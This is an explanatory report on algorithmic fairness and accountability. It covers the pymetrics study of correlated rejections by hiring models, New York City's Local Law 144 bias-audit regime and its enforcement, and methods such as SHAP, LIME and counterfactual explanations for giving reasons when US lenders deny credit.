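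In the pymetrics data, different employers shared 42 models, but few people applied to two employers that used the same one. More often, different models scored the same stored game results. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. The researchers calculated a more careful baseline from each position's own rejection rate, and the observed rate was higher than this baseline for every number of applications.

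The 4% figure represents about 20 people, because only 522 applied to exactly ten positions. Some agreement between employers is also expected, since a person badly suited to one job may be badly suited to similar ones. The researchers compared their results with an experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, rejection by every employer was about as common as it would be if employers decided independently. However, Kline and colleagues designed the applications to be equally appealing, which removed many of the differences that might lead separate employers to reject the same person.

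Bommasani and colleagues also asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through its other models, and got results for 939 people and 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each person. Because people do not apply everywhere, the researchers also limited the simulation to models that had screened applicants with overlapping job searches. In that simulation, a person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

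Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that shared algorithms exclude more people from work. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will go without one whether employers use one algorithm or many. In their main example, employers take turns hiring the highest-ranked person still available, so the runner-up at one firm may get the job at the next. Pymetrics instead uses a fixed cut-off, so someone who scores below it stays below it when others find work.

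Hedden and Raghavan's point about the total still holds, because a job that one person misses goes to someone else. The remaining concern is whether the same people, or the same groups, keep missing out on jobs. The pymetrics data cannot settle this because they do not show who was hired. Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that a shared algorithm could make discrimination easier to detect. The pymetrics study partly supports this, since researchers could examine 156 employers using one company's records.

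### Missing data and untested assumptions

About 60% of applicants had no race on record. Pymetrics asks for race in a voluntary survey after the games, but only if the employer agrees. The company had told Wilson and colleagues that more than 75% of players completed the survey, so employers that did not allow it may account for much of the missing data.

Bommasani and colleagues expect the missing data to make their totals too low, because they could not test positions where too few people stated their race. For a given position, though, missing data could make the measured disparity either too large or too small. Suppose a model recommends 125 of 250 black applicants, but only 100 of the 250 state their race, and the model recommended 40 of those. The measured selection rate is then 40% instead of 50%, which could make a fair model appear to fail. An internal pymetrics study of four clients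 found similar patterns of disclosure across demographic groups, which offers some reassurance.

The study measured recommendations rather than hires. Some employers use more than two categories, and the researchers could not see how recruiters used them. Many positions may fall outside US law, because only 16% of applicants listed the United States as their country and more than half listed none. The most common city was London.

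None of these three examinations tested whether the games predict performance at work. Wilson and colleagues said this was beyond their expertise as computer scientists. *A Silicon Valley love triangle* (Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, 2022) proposes audits that make explicit the assumptions used to justify hiring tools. The main assumption here is that people who play the games like current staff will work like them. Failing the four-fifths rule can prompt an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether a less discriminatory method would have served the employers equally well.

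With performance data, researchers could compare applicants who were equally likely to do the job well. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* describes such a method but notes that analysts sometimes lack the outcome data it needs. Employers have no such data for the applicants they reject. Bana advises letting a random selection of applicants through the first stage and seeing how they do.

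The cause of the gaps is also uncertain. Bana suspects that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. For example, someone living in poverty may take fewer risks than someone who has always been financially comfortable. The make-up of employers' current staff may contribute too, but the study did not test either explanation.

The product may have changed since the data ended in 2022, the year pymetrics was sold. A BABL AI audit from July 2025, summarised in pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, used data from 2024. Black applicants had the highest selection rate, at 59.0%, compared with 57.1% for white applicants. Pymetrics concludes that its assessments are fair, but the audit again pooled the results, so it cannot show whether the gaps in individual positions have closed.

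Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond when Fortune asked for comment on the study (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*), and Marketplace (2026) could not reach pymetrics.

### The agreement that protected the researchers

Pymetrics voluntarily gave Bommasani and colleagues the data under a contract that the researchers published with their paper. The company could not veto their findings. It had 30 days to review a draft and could require them to remove confidential company information, but it had to let them publish enough about the data to report their results fully. If the findings were negative, pymetrics could start fixing the problems and have its efforts described in the publication.

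The protection had limits. Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice, and the researchers would then have had to stop using the data. Pymetrics could therefore have cut the study short, even though it had no power over the conclusions. The researchers also could not share the data without permission and had to delete them when the agreement ended, so another team would need pymetrics to supply the records again to check the results.

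Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data or collecting information on race. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the European Union already does for very large online platforms.

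## New York City's Local Law 144: a required bias audit with published results

Pymetrics paid for BABL AI's audit because New York City forbids employers to use certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city council passed this rule, Local Law 144, in 2021, and it began to apply in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. However, employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and researchers have found few published audits.

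### Which tools the law covers

The law and its rules, collected in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), apply to software that screens candidates for jobs or employees for promotion in the city. They cover only software that uses machine learning, statistics or a similar technique to produce a simple output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation. The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which under the 2023 rules means that the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

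Two employers using the same product can therefore have different duties. An employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each needs an audit. One that gives the score and a single interview equal weight, and never lets the score overrule anything, does not need one.

### What the auditor calculates

The auditor must not have used, developed or distributed the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor can still commission and pay for the audit.

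Auditors normally use historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real applicants, which may come from several employers. An employer that already uses the tool may rely on a pooled audit only if it gave the auditor its own records, but the rules set no minimum share. An employer using the tool for the first time may rely entirely on other employers' records. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead, and the published summary must explain why and give the data's source.

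For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. The groups are the two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of sex with race or ethnicity, so a full audit has 23 impact ratios.

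The scoring rate can miss a large gap because few employers hire everyone above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, women's selection rate is a quarter of men's. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring disparities across the whole range of scores.

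Auditors may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary gives the group's size and rate. In the city's example of 2,571 applicants, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.79 for Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90, so the exemption has a sound statistical basis. However, it mainly disadvantages Indigenous applicants. In the audits that Wright and colleagues read, it removed 20% of the ratios, mostly for Indigenous groups.

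### What employers must publish

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the latest audit in the jobs section of its website. The summary includes the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, each group's rates and impact ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also state when it began using the tool and keep this information online for at least six months after last using it.

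At least ten business days before using the tool, an employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

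### What the law leaves out

Local Law 144 does not set a minimum result that a tool must achieve in its bias audit. Another example in the city's rules is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", with an impact ratio of 0.58 for white applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could publish those figures and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though it might be breaking other discrimination laws.

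The law also doesn't require audits to include error rates or evidence that high scorers do the job better, so a tool that picked applicants at random could get a good audit result.

The law does not require auditors to test for bias by age or disability. Groves and colleagues, cited by Gerchick and colleagues, attribute this partly to industry lobbying while the city was writing its rules. Rejected applicants also have no right to an explanation. An applicant may learn from the notice that the tool assesses problem-solving, but not how she scored or why. The city keeps no central repository of audits, so anyone who wants to compare them has to search each employer's website.

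### Why a missing audit proves nothing

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues asked 155 students at Cornell University to look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. The students checked 391 employers, mostly ones that had recently hired Cornell graduates, and spent up to 30 minutes on each. After verifying the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

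The study could not establish whether these numbers reflect widespread lawbreaking. Researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law, because an employer with no audit online may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can't interpret a missing audit because it can't tell whether the employer needed one.

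Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. Wright and colleagues would remove most of employers' discretion to decide whether the law applies to them by covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result.

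### Do employers publish only good results?

The reports Wright and colleagues found contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8, possibly because employers with worse results did not publish them. A low ratio could help a rejected applicant or a federal regulator bring a discrimination case, and the law offers no protection against that. The researchers calculated that fines for not publishing would total at most $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit could cost far more.

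The best evidence for selective publication comes from interviews with auditors in a companion study. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the results. Wright and colleagues also knew of an employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though the employer may have done so because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

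The high ratios are weaker evidence. Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier study than it seems to, because a full audit contains many ratios. If each of 23 ratios had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, the rate in the earlier study, about 41% of audits would contain at least one. Some employers evidently do publish unflattering figures. Small groups and chance may account for some of the low ratios, while pooling data across jobs and employers can hide others, as it did for pymetrics.

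### How much the published figures can tell a reader

Missing data makes many of the ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues found that some applicants had no recorded race or sex. They calculated how far a group's selection rate could move if all the unknown applicants belonged to that group:

selected / (applied + unknown) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + unknown) / (applied + unknown)

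The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. Dividing each limit by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio. The table applies this method to the city's example of 2,571 applicants, which leaves out another 250 whose sex or race is unknown.

| Group | Published impact ratio | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
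|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.97 | 0.60 | 1.33 |
| Asian | 0.95 | 0.67 | 1.23 |
| Black | 0.84 | 0.51 | 1.27 |
| Native American | 0.85 | 0.12 | 1.78 |

In the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this calculation. The calculation is deliberately extreme, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers instead assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%.

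Test data was the basis of 16% of the reports, and at least one auditor used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. Such an audit does not measure how the tool treats real people. Even when auditors used historical data, readers often could not tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit. Several employers' reports on tools made by one vendor, HireVue, contained identical results, probably because they shared the same analysis.

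The researchers also could not find the date of first use, which the law requires, in 86% of audits, or the job in question in 62%. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the earlier results. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

### Enforcement by the city

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. Applicants are unlikely to know when they have grounds for one. In the *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's head told the city council that the department had received few complaints. She also said that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law when it passed.

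In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had checked 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. State auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who conducted them, the data and methods, and public posting. Both write for DCI Consulting, which carries out Local Law 144 audits.

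The state auditors also made test calls to 311, the city's information and complaints line. Three-quarters of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers comply. The comparison of 32 companies is also limited, because it covered only employers that had published something.

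The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and consult the city's technology office. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the state had found.

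The department's attitude may have changed since then. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that, under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, the department has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and an early focus on algorithmic decision-making. The firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. None of this changes what an audit must contain, and the city does not appear to have amended the 2023 rules. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not change Local Law 144.

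### The case for the law

Wright and colleagues think the law has achieved something despite its flaws. Employers that comply have to measure what their software does and discuss whether they need it, and one told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Nobody knows whether the people who replaced the software were less biased. Employers don't have to publish selection rates for human screening, so an applicant who reads a poor audit can't tell whether asking for a human reviewer would help.

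The law has also created a market for auditors. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditing organisations and turned their reports into a public dataset. Outsiders had almost nothing comparable before. The city used lists from Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union to choose the 32 companies it checked. BABL AI's pooled figures for pymetrics are also public because of the law, so readers can compare them with the later results for individual positions.

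Several of the weaknesses would be easy to fix. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register each audit with the city before using a tool, and that the city keep every version in one public place. This would preserve old results, and an official who found an unregistered tool would no longer have to search the employer's website for its audit. Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum impact ratio, though they acknowledge that any figure would be arbitrary. A minimum would give employers a reason to fix a tool, but it could encourage them to pool data until the tool passed.

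### Federal policy and the incentive to test

Local Law 144 relies partly on other laws to give its figures consequences. Under US employment law, an employer can be liable for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral test or rule disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally. The federal government has largely stopped enforcing this principle in employment. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's 1978 guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. New York based its impact ratio on these guidelines. By late October the EEOC had asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

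The EEOC also voted in July 2026 to scrap the EEO-1 report, in which employers give the race and sex of their staff, according to an opinion article opposing the move, *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied* (Morrissette, 2026). Local Law 144 defines its groups by reference to that report, so the city may need to write its own definitions if the report is discontinued.

National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the Justice Department's opinion does not change the underlying statute or stop private and state-law claims. An employer that publishes a low ratio therefore faces less risk from federal regulators, but applicants can still sue. Employers outside New York may see less reason to test, and an employer that adjusts a tool to close a racial gap may fear being accused of intentional discrimination. Bloomberg Government's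 *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing. Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate-Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* advises employers to keep documenting why their screening methods are necessary for the job, which a Local Law 144 audit does not require.

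## Credit denials in the United States: computing and checking the reasons

US lenders have had to give specific reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whereas Local Law 144 gives rejected job applicants no right to an explanation. Some lenders now predict default with models that have hundreds of inputs, and use separate software to work out which inputs counted most against each applicant. Different software can produce different reasons for the same refusal. In an evaluation published in 2023, some tools reliably identified inputs that mattered, while others did no better than choosing inputs at random.

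### What a lender has to tell a refused applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require a lender that refuses an application to disclose its principal reasons in an adverse action notice. Lenders must send similar notices when they worsen the terms of an existing account or charge someone more because of a credit report. The reasons can help people correct errors in their credit files, manage their finances and notice possible discrimination.

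Regulation B, the federal rule that implements ECOA, requires the reasons to be specific, so a lender cannot just write that the applicant's score was too low. Lenders generally list no more than four, because official guidance discourages longer lists. They don't have to explain how a reason affected the decision, or even whether a figure was too high or too low. A notice can give "length of employment" as a reason without adding that eight months was too short.

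*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) describes two steps in producing a notice. The lender first identifies the inputs that most raised the applicant's predicted risk relative to a baseline, such as the average applicant. It then translates them into reason codes, which are standard phrases such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Several inputs can share a code. For example, a model may count payments 30, 60 and 90 days late separately, while the notice mentions only late payments. Some reasons come from outside the model. If a lender automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy on file, the bankruptcy is the reason, whatever risk the model predicted.

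The translation can lose information. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) gives the example of a model in which late mortgage payments signal much more risk when the balance is $200,000 than when it is $50,000. A notice that mentions only late payments is incomplete, but one that also mentions the balance might lead the applicant to pay down the mortgage and fall behind on other loans.

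### Shapley values: dividing the risk among the inputs

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. In credit, the players are the inputs, and the proceeds are the difference between the applicant's predicted risk and the baseline. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that does not include i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the risk the model predicts from only the inputs in S, and the sum covers every possible S. The formula is equivalent to adding the inputs one at a time, recording how much the prediction changes when i is added, and averaging that change over every possible order.

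Suppose a lender's model has two inputs and predicts these risks of default for an applicant with late payments and high card use:

| What the model knows | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither factor | 10% |
| Late payments only | 20% |
| High card use only | 30% |
| Both factors | 60% |

Late payments add 10 points if the model receives them first (from 10% to 20%) and 30 points if it receives them second (from 30% to 60%), an average of 20. High card use adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, an average of 30. The two averages add up to 50 points, the full difference between 10% and 60%. The lender would list card use first.

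Separately, the two factors would add 10 and 20 points, but together they add 50. The method splits the extra 20 points equally, giving shares of 20 and 30. Someone who sees only those shares can't tell that the factors interact, so Shapley values would also hide the link between late payments and mortgage balance in FinRegLab's example.

Two inputs require four predictions, and each extra input doubles the number, so 44 inputs would require more than 17 trillion. The usual software, SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), therefore uses approximations. It also produces negative values for inputs that lowered the risk. A lender that ranks inputs by the size of their values and ignores the sign could list a long credit history as a reason for refusal even though it helped the applicant.

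### LIME: fitting a simple formula around one applicant

Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME) approximates the model's behaviour near one applicant. The software makes many altered copies of the applicant's data and runs each through the model. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the applicant:

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, with the w's chosen to minimise Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

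In this formula, z is an altered copy, f(z) is the model's prediction for it, g(z) is the simple formula's prediction, and π(z) is larger for copies closer to the applicant. Each w shows how much its input matters for copies close to the applicant.

If we treat an unknown factor as absent, the four cases in the table can serve as LIME's copies. With equal weights, the best-fitting formula gives late payments 20 points and card use 30, the same as the Shapley values. But LIME gives distant copies less weight. If it ignored the most distant one, which has neither factor, the formula would give late payments 30 points and card use 40. The formula would then match the other three cases exactly but predict a risk of minus 10% for someone with neither factor, because it only describes applicants similar to this one.

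A setting controls how much the copies can differ from the applicant, and changing it can change the explanation. Suppose risk jumps when card use passes 80% of the limit but is otherwise constant. For an applicant at 85%, card use would appear to have no effect if the copies stayed within two percentage points, but a large effect if they ranged up to 20 points away. The software also generates the copies at random, so two runs may give different explanations.

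### Counterfactual explanations: searching for the smallest change

To produce a counterfactual explanation, the software looks for the smallest change that would have led to approval. It finds the altered applicant x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≤ t

where x is the actual applicant, d measures the size of the change and t is the highest risk the lender accepts. If the lender in the example accepts risks up to 25%, reducing card use is enough, because it brings the risk down to 20%. Removing the late payments would leave it at 30%. The explanation would therefore mention only card use, although Shapley values attribute 20 of the 50 points to late payments. If the lender accepted only risks up to 15%, both factors would have to change.

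Someone has to decide what counts as a small change, because paying off $2,000 of card debt is hard to compare with waiting a year for a late payment to age. Programs often scale each change by how much that input usually varies. They also need limits on which changes are allowed. A credit history can get longer within a year but not shorter, and few people can double their income.

The companies that Blattner and colleagues studied searched in different ways. One took the four changeable inputs with the highest Shapley values and improved them in equal steps until the model approved the applicant. Another looked for a group of approved applicants whose finances the rejected applicant could most easily match. Others used algorithms to search many combinations of inputs.

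Even a correct answer about the model may be poor advice, because changing one input can affect others. An applicant who pays off a credit card with a personal loan has reduced her card use, but the new loan may cancel much of the benefit.

### How the baseline and correlated inputs change the reasons

Regulation B lets a lender compare a refused applicant with the average applicant or with people who only just qualified. The choice can reverse the order of the reasons for the denial, even for a model simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose a scorecard adds five points of risk for each late payment and three for every 10 percentage points of the credit card limit used. An applicant has three late payments and uses 80% of her limit.

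| Comparison group | Average late payments | Average card use | Points from late payments | Points from card use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1 | 60% | 10 | 6 |
| Applicants who only just qualified | 1 | 30% | 10 | 15 |

Late payments are the main reason in the first comparison and card use in the second. Each answer is correct for its baseline, so an examiner can't check the notice without knowing which baseline the lender used.

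Correlated inputs cause a different problem, because the software has to fill in values for the inputs it treats as missing. Suppose a model uses only late payments, and predicts a 50% risk for applicants who have them and 10% for those who don't. Half of all applicants have late payments, so the average predicted risk is 30%, but 80% of applicants with high card use have late payments. A refused applicant has both late payments and high card use.

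One version of the Shapley method fills in unknown values from applicants chosen at random. Late payments then get all 20 points of the difference between 30% and 50%, and card use gets none. Another version uses applicants who share the known values. In that version, knowing only that card use is high raises the expected risk to 42%, so card use gets 6 points and late payments get 14, even though the model ignores card use. The first version avoids giving points to an ignored input, but it may run the model on impossible applicants, such as someone who has been 60 days late on a payment but never 30 days late.

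Correlated inputs can also divide the points for a single reason. If three inputs record late payments and share 30 points equally, an unrelated input with 12 points will rank above each of them. Adding up the points for related inputs before ranking avoids this.

### Testing the tools on real credit data

FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, carried out the 2023 evaluation with researchers at Stanford. Seven companies took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers also tested open-source versions of SHAP and LIME. JPMorgan Chase, the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth and Flourish Ventures funded the work.

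Blattner and colleagues trained four models to predict credit card default, using credit bureau data on people who applied for a card in 2011 and 2012. The two simpler models, a logistic regression (a weighted sum of inputs converted to a probability) and a small neural network, each used 44 inputs. The other two, an XGBoost model and a larger neural network, each used 652. Every company received the same models and the same 3,000 refused applicants, whose predicted risk of default was above 10%. Five companies named the four inputs that counted most against each applicant, and the researchers produced four more sets of answers with the open-source tools.

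Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers tested fidelity, their term for faithfulness, in two indirect ways. First, they looked for other applicants with nearly the same values for the four named inputs. If those inputs explained the refusal, the model should refuse most of these people too. Second, they changed the four inputs, generally in the applicant's favour, and checked whether the model would then approve her. For comparison, they repeated both tests with four inputs chosen at random.

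| | SHAP, ranked by signed value | LIME | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models: similar applicants approved (lower is better) | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Complex models: approved after changes (higher is better) | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Logistic regression: similar applicants approved | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Logistic regression: approved after changes | 9% | 16% | 2% |

For the complex models, the best SHAP tools clearly identified relevant inputs, while LIME was often little better than chance. Changing the inputs LIME named sometimes raised the predicted risk. But on the logistic regression, LIME did better than SHAP in the second test, perhaps because LIME also relies on a linear formula. How a lender uses a tool also matters. When developers ranked SHAP values by size and ignored the sign, the complex models approved about one in five of the similar applicants, compared with one in 25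 when they used the sign.

Consistency measures whether different tools name the same inputs for the same applicant. For the logistic regression, pairs of SHAP tools that used the sign agreed on an average of 2.4 inputs out of four. The average fell to 1.8 for the complex models, while pairs of LIME tools agreed on only 0.3. Much of the disagreement among the better tools came from closely related inputs, such as two measures of monthly card balances. FinRegLab therefore considers grouping related inputs into broader reason codes especially important for complex models.

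Grouping inputs can also hide unreliable results. When the researchers sorted inputs into four categories by type of loan, the LIME tools agreed on 3.6 out of four reasons for the logistic regression, while the SHAP tools agreed on 3.2. Almost any two explanations will match if the categories are broad enough. A lender therefore needs to test fidelity on individual inputs before grouping them.

The same tool also gave different reasons for different models. When researchers applied SHAP to the XGBoost model and the larger neural network, only 30% of the inputs named as reasons matched. Two lenders that refuse someone based on the same credit file could therefore give mostly different reasons, and both lists could be accurate.

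The usability test asked companies to find changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. For the logistic regression, they suggested eight changes on average, and these led to approval for 80% of applicants. For the XGBoost model, they suggested 62 changes on average, and only 36% of applicants would have been approved. One tool reached 98%, but it required an average of 235 changes per person. About a quarter of the changes proposed for the XGBoost model were larger than any seen over a year in the data. Some applicants were far from the cut-off, so they may have had no easy route to approval.

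For about a third of applicants, the suggested changes involved none of the inputs the same company had cited as reasons for the refusal. A notice that accurately explains a refusal may therefore be a poor guide to getting approved.

These results come from 2023 tools and from models that had not gone through the checks a real lender would run. The study could not test the final reason codes because the credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs from the companies. It also did not test whether consumers understood the explanations.

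### Why methods disagree, and what no attribution can guarantee

In the two-input example, Shapley values gave 20 and 30 points, LIME could give 30 and 40, and the counterfactual explanation mentioned only card use. All three were calculated correctly, but the methods describe different things. Shapley values divide up the whole difference between the applicant's score and a baseline, LIME describes how the model behaves for similar applicants, and a counterfactual explanation describes one set of changes that would move the applicant across the cut-off. Correlated inputs, random sampling and developers' errors in setting up the tools add further disagreement.

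Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for sufficiently flexible models, some explanation methods can do no better than guessing at whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the prediction. The result covers methods for which the shares assigned to inputs add up to the difference between the prediction and its baseline, and the explanation of two models added together is the sum of their separate explanations. Shapley values have both properties.

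A model with one input shows why. Suppose two lenders' models both predict an average risk of 10%, and both predict 40% for an applicant who uses 85% of her card limit. Card use is the only input, so its Shapley value is 30 points in both models. But if she used 80% of her limit instead, her predicted risk would fall slightly in one model and rise slightly in the other.

Shapley values can still be useful despite the theorem, which concerns what they can guarantee for any flexible model. Blattner and colleagues measured how well they worked on average for four particular models. The theorem also doesn't apply to models with a restricted form, such as the scorecard above, where every late payment adds five points. Some lenders restrict complex models too, for example by requiring that predicted risk never fall as late payments rise. A lender that wants to know what would happen if card use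 fell by five points can run the model with the new figure, a direct test of the kind Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

### The case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin argues that lenders should use models that people can read, rather than explaining complex ones after the fact. An after-the-fact explanation cannot match a complex model in every case, because if it did, the lender could use the explanation as the model. Some explanations will therefore be wrong, and an applicant cannot tell whether hers is.

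The usual reply is that complex models predict better, and the evaluation partly supports this. The XGBoost model ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter 87.1% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the logistic regression. A lender that gave up this accuracy would refuse some people who would have repaid. The complex models also generally had smaller gaps between racial groups.

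However, Blattner and colleagues did not test the strongest readable alternatives. Their logistic regression had 44 inputs and little tuning. Explainable boosting machines, the type of model Amsterdam used, have come close to XGBoost on other data. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) used explanations of a complex model to choose inputs for a readable one. On loans from Lending Club, a US lending platform, the readable model performed about as well as the complex one with ten inputs. These results suggest that a lender should build a good readable model and measure the loss of accuracy before deciding that it needs a complex one.

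A lender with a readable model still has to choose a baseline, and for the simple scorecard that choice reversed the order of the reasons.

### Records that make a reason reproducible

An examiner who wants to check one refusal needs to repeat the whole calculation, from the credit file to the wording of the notice.

| Record | Why the examiner needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version, cut-off and automatic refusal rules | A retrained model may give another score, and the refusal may not have come from the model |
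| The applicant's inputs at the time of the decision | Credit files change as lenders report new payments |
| The baseline, including the data behind it | A different comparison group can reorder the reasons |
| The explanation method and software version | SHAP, LIME and counterfactual searches can give different answers |
| The settings, such as the ranking rule, number of samples and random seed | Different settings can change the result even with the same method |
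| The table that converts inputs to reason codes | Grouping determines what the applicant finally reads |

For counterfactual explanations, the settings include the distance measure and the limits on what could change. For LIME, they include how much the altered copies could differ from the applicant's data.

Regulation B requires lenders to keep consumer applications, and the information they used to evaluate them, for 25 months after notifying the applicant. It doesn't mention baselines or software settings, so a lender could meet the rule and still be unable to reproduce its reasons for a denial.

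Reproducing a reason doesn't prove that it is faithful. A program that picked four inputs at random would pick the same four every time if the lender saved the random seed. The lender should therefore also keep the results of fidelity tests like those in the 2023 evaluation for each version of the model.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Accurate reasons for individual refusals don't show whether a model treats groups fairly. Under the traditional disparate-impact test, someone challenging a lender must first show that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The lender can respond that the practice meets a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. The challenger can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would reasonably meet the same need.

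Lenders have usually looked for such alternatives by finding the inputs that contribute most to the gap between groups and removing or adjusting them. Blattner and colleagues compared this approach with automated methods. In joint optimisation, the software trains the model to reduce both prediction errors and the gap between groups. In adversarial debiasing, a second model detects disparities in the first model's predictions, and the developers use the results to correct the first model during training.

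With a cut-off of 20% default risk, the original XGBoost model approved about 56% of black and Hispanic applicants and 78% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.72. The credit data did not include race, so the researchers inferred it from names and addresses. Removing the inputs that contributed most to the gap generally made the model less accurate and did little to improve fairness, probably because correlated inputs remained.

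The automated methods did much better. The fairest model from each of three methods raised the approval rate for black and Hispanic applicants by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points, while the rate for white applicants rose by 2, 0 and 8 points. Raising the impact ratio by about 0.1 typically lowered the ranking measure by 2.5 points from 87.1%. The improvements largely carried over to a second dataset with a higher proportion of black and Hispanic applicants.

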